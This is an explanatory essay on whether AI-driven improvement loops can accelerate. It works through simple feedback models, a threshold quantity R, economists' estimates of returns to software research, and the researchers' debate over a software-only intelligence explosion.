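Hyperagents and AIDE² both produced agents that seem better at part of the work of improving agents, but the gains did not keep growing in either case. A simple model shows how strong the feedback would have to be for gains to keep growing.

### One number, r

Suppose one round of an improvement loop adds one unit of improvement, and every unit leads to r further units in the next round. The second round then adds r, the third adds r², and the total is

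1 + r + r² + r³ + …

When r is below 1, this total approaches 1/(1 − r). When r is 1 or more, it grows without limit.

| Gain in each round | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Round 3 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Round 4 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 1.331 |
| Round 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 1.4641 |
| Total after five rounds | 1.1111 | 1.9375 | 6.1051 |
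| Eventual total | 1.11 | 2 | no limit |

Five rounds may not be enough to tell whether r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, is above 1. If the first gain is 1, an r of 0.9 gives a total gain of 4.1 after five rounds, about two-thirds of the 6.1 for an r of 1.1. However many rounds follow, the total for 0.9 never exceeds 10, while the total for 1.1 grows without limit.

ENIGMA's loop allows a rough estimate of r. After the first of its four rounds, each gain was between 25 and 46 per cent of the one before. That suggests r is well below 1, although the unsolved problems were also getting harder, so a later gain of the same size reflects more improvement than an earlier one.

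A loop can improve steadily for a long time with r near zero if something outside it keeps supplying improvements. Suppose a language model contributes one unit of improvement every round. With r = 0, the total after fifty rounds is 50. With r = 0.1, each round's gain soon settles at 1.11 and the total is about 55. Growth is almost linear in both cases. SATLUTION and Magellan probably work much like this, with unchanging language models supplying the ideas.

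A curve can get steeper even without feedback. If each unit is a 1 per cent speedup, fifty rounds with r = 0 make a program 64 per cent faster, because each speedup applies to an already faster program.

### What changes r

The first influence on r is the share of the process that an improvement affects. Suppose an improver spends 5 per cent of each round running one component. Doubling its speed frees 2.5 per cent of the round, enough for about 2.6 per cent more attempts. If gains rise in proportion to attempts, r is about 0.026. If the component took up the whole round, the same doubling would allow twice as many attempts, and r would be 1. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel affected only about 5 per cent of Gemini's training. A compiler that recompiles itself soon reaches a fixed point, where r is zero.

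The model includes only an improvement's benefit in the next round, but a faster component stays fast and helps in every later round. Even a small benefit would eventually compound if new improvements never became harder to find.

Improvements usually become harder to make, so r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, falls. If r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.2 after each round, the gains are 1, 1.2, 1.2, 0.96 and 0.58, so measuring only the first two rounds would suggest acceleration.

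The delay between rounds doesn't change r, but it determines how quickly improvement happens. At r = 1.1, the gain per round doubles about every seven rounds. If a round takes 83 minutes, as SATLUTION's benchmark does, doubling takes about ten hours. If a round takes six months of work on a new language model, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

Smaller gains also cost more to measure. Detecting an improvement half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many test runs, so a loop with a fixed budget can test fewer proposals. Weco could not afford enough runs to settle its ignition test. Testing less would save money, but the loop would accept more changes that scored well only by chance, and those don't help the next round.

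### Positive recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines feedback in terms of work, which in the formal model means counted steps of computation. A system shows "positive recursive gain" when two conditions hold:

1. The old system helped to create the new one. Changing some part of the old system would have changed how the new one came about.
2. The new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the old one, or a larger improvement that the old one could not make with the same work and information.

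The limit on information matters because a good hint can replace a lot of work. "Comparable" means each improvement is measured relative to the system that made it. Otherwise, a new system could pass the test just by starting closer to some fixed score.

What Sunehag calls recursive improvement requires every system in a chain to show positive recursive gain over the one that produced it, under the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work. A single such improvement is not enough. This requirement limits the length of the chain. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, and each later one of the same size has to take fewer, there can be at most 999 reductions. A longer chain needs larger improvements or more information.

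One example that meets the definition is a small program that searches an unsorted list for a string of zeros and ones. It splits the list by one digit after another and keeps both halves of every split. A later search can start from a half that an earlier search set aside, so each round takes less work than the one before. If someone undoes the first split made in a round, the next round takes as much work as that round did, which shows that the saving comes from the program's own earlier work. The example covers a finite series of searches, chosen in advance.

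The definition is harder to apply to a language-model agent because it requires comparing the least work each system needs to succeed, which researchers can only estimate from a limited number of runs. For systems that behave randomly, Sunehag compares the work each needs to succeed with the same reliability. The hyperagent experiment that transferred only the meta agent comes close to this test for a single step.

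Sunehag also distinguishes recursive gain from the speed of progress. Suppose an improvement needs 100 hours of work by a team that can supply 10 hours a day, and two days of computing that can run at the same time. The improvement takes ten days. If the next one needs 40 hours of human work and six days of computing, it takes six days. Progress has sped up even though the second improvement needs more computing.

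Growing outside resources can also make a lab's progress accelerate, even if each improvement takes more total work than the last. Sunehag cites GitHub, a site where programmers store code, which reported 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers train new models partly on this kind of code.

### A threshold for self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats AI research as a continuous process instead of a series of rounds. People, computers and testing procedures are all part of the system. The model's central quantity is

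R = χa/σ

where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If R is below 1, its effect fades. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, for example, R is 0.75.

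In the basic model, more staff or computing power speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, because a lab that works twice as fast also reaches the harder problems twice as fast. Rapid progress is therefore possible with R below 1, and a system with R slightly above 1 may at first seem to progress at an ordinary pace. However fast the research goes, the effect of an extra improvement cannot grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before the improvement produces a better research system. With R = 1.1 and a delay of half a year, the effect takes at least 3.6 years to double, as in the simple model.

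Burtsev simulated several values of a. The next table adds the highest R in each scenario, calculated from the formula.

| Feedback strength, a | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the second row, feedback far below the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the third row, R stays above 1 only until growing difficulty pushes it back down.

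These dates depend on several assumptions. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys, set the delay at half a year, and placed human-level AI and superintelligence at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to a fixed ceiling. The model also assumes that χ rises as AI improves. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly, and Burtsev presents the results as illustrations, not forecasts. The results show how strongly the dates depend on a, but they don't show which row is more likely.

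The threshold can also apply to a group of labs. Suppose each of two labs has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither would amplify its own gains alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Measuring a single lab's loop could miss this feedback between labs, which happens through published papers and shared code.

### Estimates from software research

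Economists have studied a similar question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), it is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software and E is research effort. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly, a larger λ means that extra effort helps more, and θ is a constant. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

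If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles E, and the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). With β = 1, each doubling takes about 12 per cent longer than the last if λ = 0.83, and 13 per cent less time if λ = 1.2. In the second case, if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. That is impossible, so the model must fail at some point. The model still shows why progress slows when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Burtsev's R reduces to this same ratio when feedback and hardening are constant and there is no delay.

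Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play. The group measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95 per cent interval, roughly 0.54 to 1.12, includes the threshold.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveyed SAT solvers, computer vision, linear programming and reinforcement learning. All four median estimates were above 1, but none significantly so. Each was based on a single average rate of progress and a count of researchers who had published on the topic.

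The same method gives much lower returns for the economy as a whole. According to Epoch AI, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the United States in 2020, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Bloom's team also found that research effort had risen while research productivity fell in many industries and firms.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, gives two estimates of r for language models. The first, based on counts of published papers, puts r above 1 with at least 90 per cent probability. The second uses data from OpenAI and other sources, in which computing power for research grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. Weighting computing power at two-thirds of the research input gives an r of about 0.96.

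Both estimates cover a period when labs were buying many more chips. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, only a third of the input grows, and the effective r falls by a factor of three. That puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. If progress strictly requires more computing power for experiments, no value of r would be high enough.

The estimate of r could also be too low, because the input data leave out many academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than those at AI companies. Including them would lower the growth in effort and raise r. The model also treats better AI as more researchers of the same quality, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a much smarter one is worth.

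### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios. They disagreed about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI keeps accelerating AI research on a fixed stock of chips until AI has improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, because he thinks the evidence does not support high confidence. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. He thinks AI will probably automate the whole research process within a few years, and that weaknesses such as its need for large amounts of data will then disappear quickly.

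People who expect strong feedback base their case mainly on broadly capable systems rather than narrow loops. Good's argument was about a machine better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the question in terms of returns, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns to better brains. On this view, a low r for a kernel or a SAT solver is expected, because each affects only a small part of AI research, while full automation would affect nearly all of it.

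Sceptics can reply that gains shrink even in narrow loops, which are the easy case because they have clear scores and quick tests. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a related argument that models will do more and more of the work of building their successors, but friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. An agent can improve one test score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Three or four agents help a researcher greatly, but few people could find useful daily tasks for 300, and Lambert expects AI managers to meet the same limit. People also still decide who gets the computing power.

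Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research does have measurable goals that matter, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods found on narrow tasks can also turn out to be general. Researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation. But most of ASI-Arch's gain did not carry over to new benchmarks, so each method's generality needs to be tested.

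Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel quotes, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. In Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a report on another of Patel's debates, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten similarly separates research with a clear target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. In O'Neill's view, the decision to train a model to predict the next word of large amounts of text came from human intuition, and it is unknown whether AI can make such leaps. All the loops in the earlier sections that used a fixed score had a clear target, so their success is little evidence of how AI would do at open-ended science.

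The two sides also interpret the role of data differently. Ho and Whitfill write that an intelligence explosion would look less likely if better data had produced most software progress. A study that Patel commissioned found that data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first stage of a language model's training) than architecture did. Patel replies that most of the gain came from better filtering and computer-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. If so, an automated researcher could produce it too.

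The most detailed case for strong feedback is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It accepts that progress gets harder, as Bloom's team found, but concludes that software has probably still improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. If so, once AI can do all the research, much more advanced systems might follow within months, without any new chips.

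Forethought's critics object that experiments need computing power and that training a new model takes months. Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that experiments and training need, so both could keep speeding up. This reply depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models, and ASI-Arch's designs show that they sometimes do not.

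In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them from Google DeepMind, take a position between the two. They accept that AI research by AI could produce accelerating growth, but expect it to level off eventually into an S-shaped curve, as growth in finite systems usually does. Nobody yet knows at what point it would start to level off.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now help more than further modelling. They propose, among other experiments, giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. Experiments on improvement loops would be a cheap way to start, since an experimenter can vary the computing budget while keeping the language model fixed, or vary the model while keeping the budget fixed. Checking whether the results hold for the largest models would still require as much computing power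 as a leading lab uses to train one.
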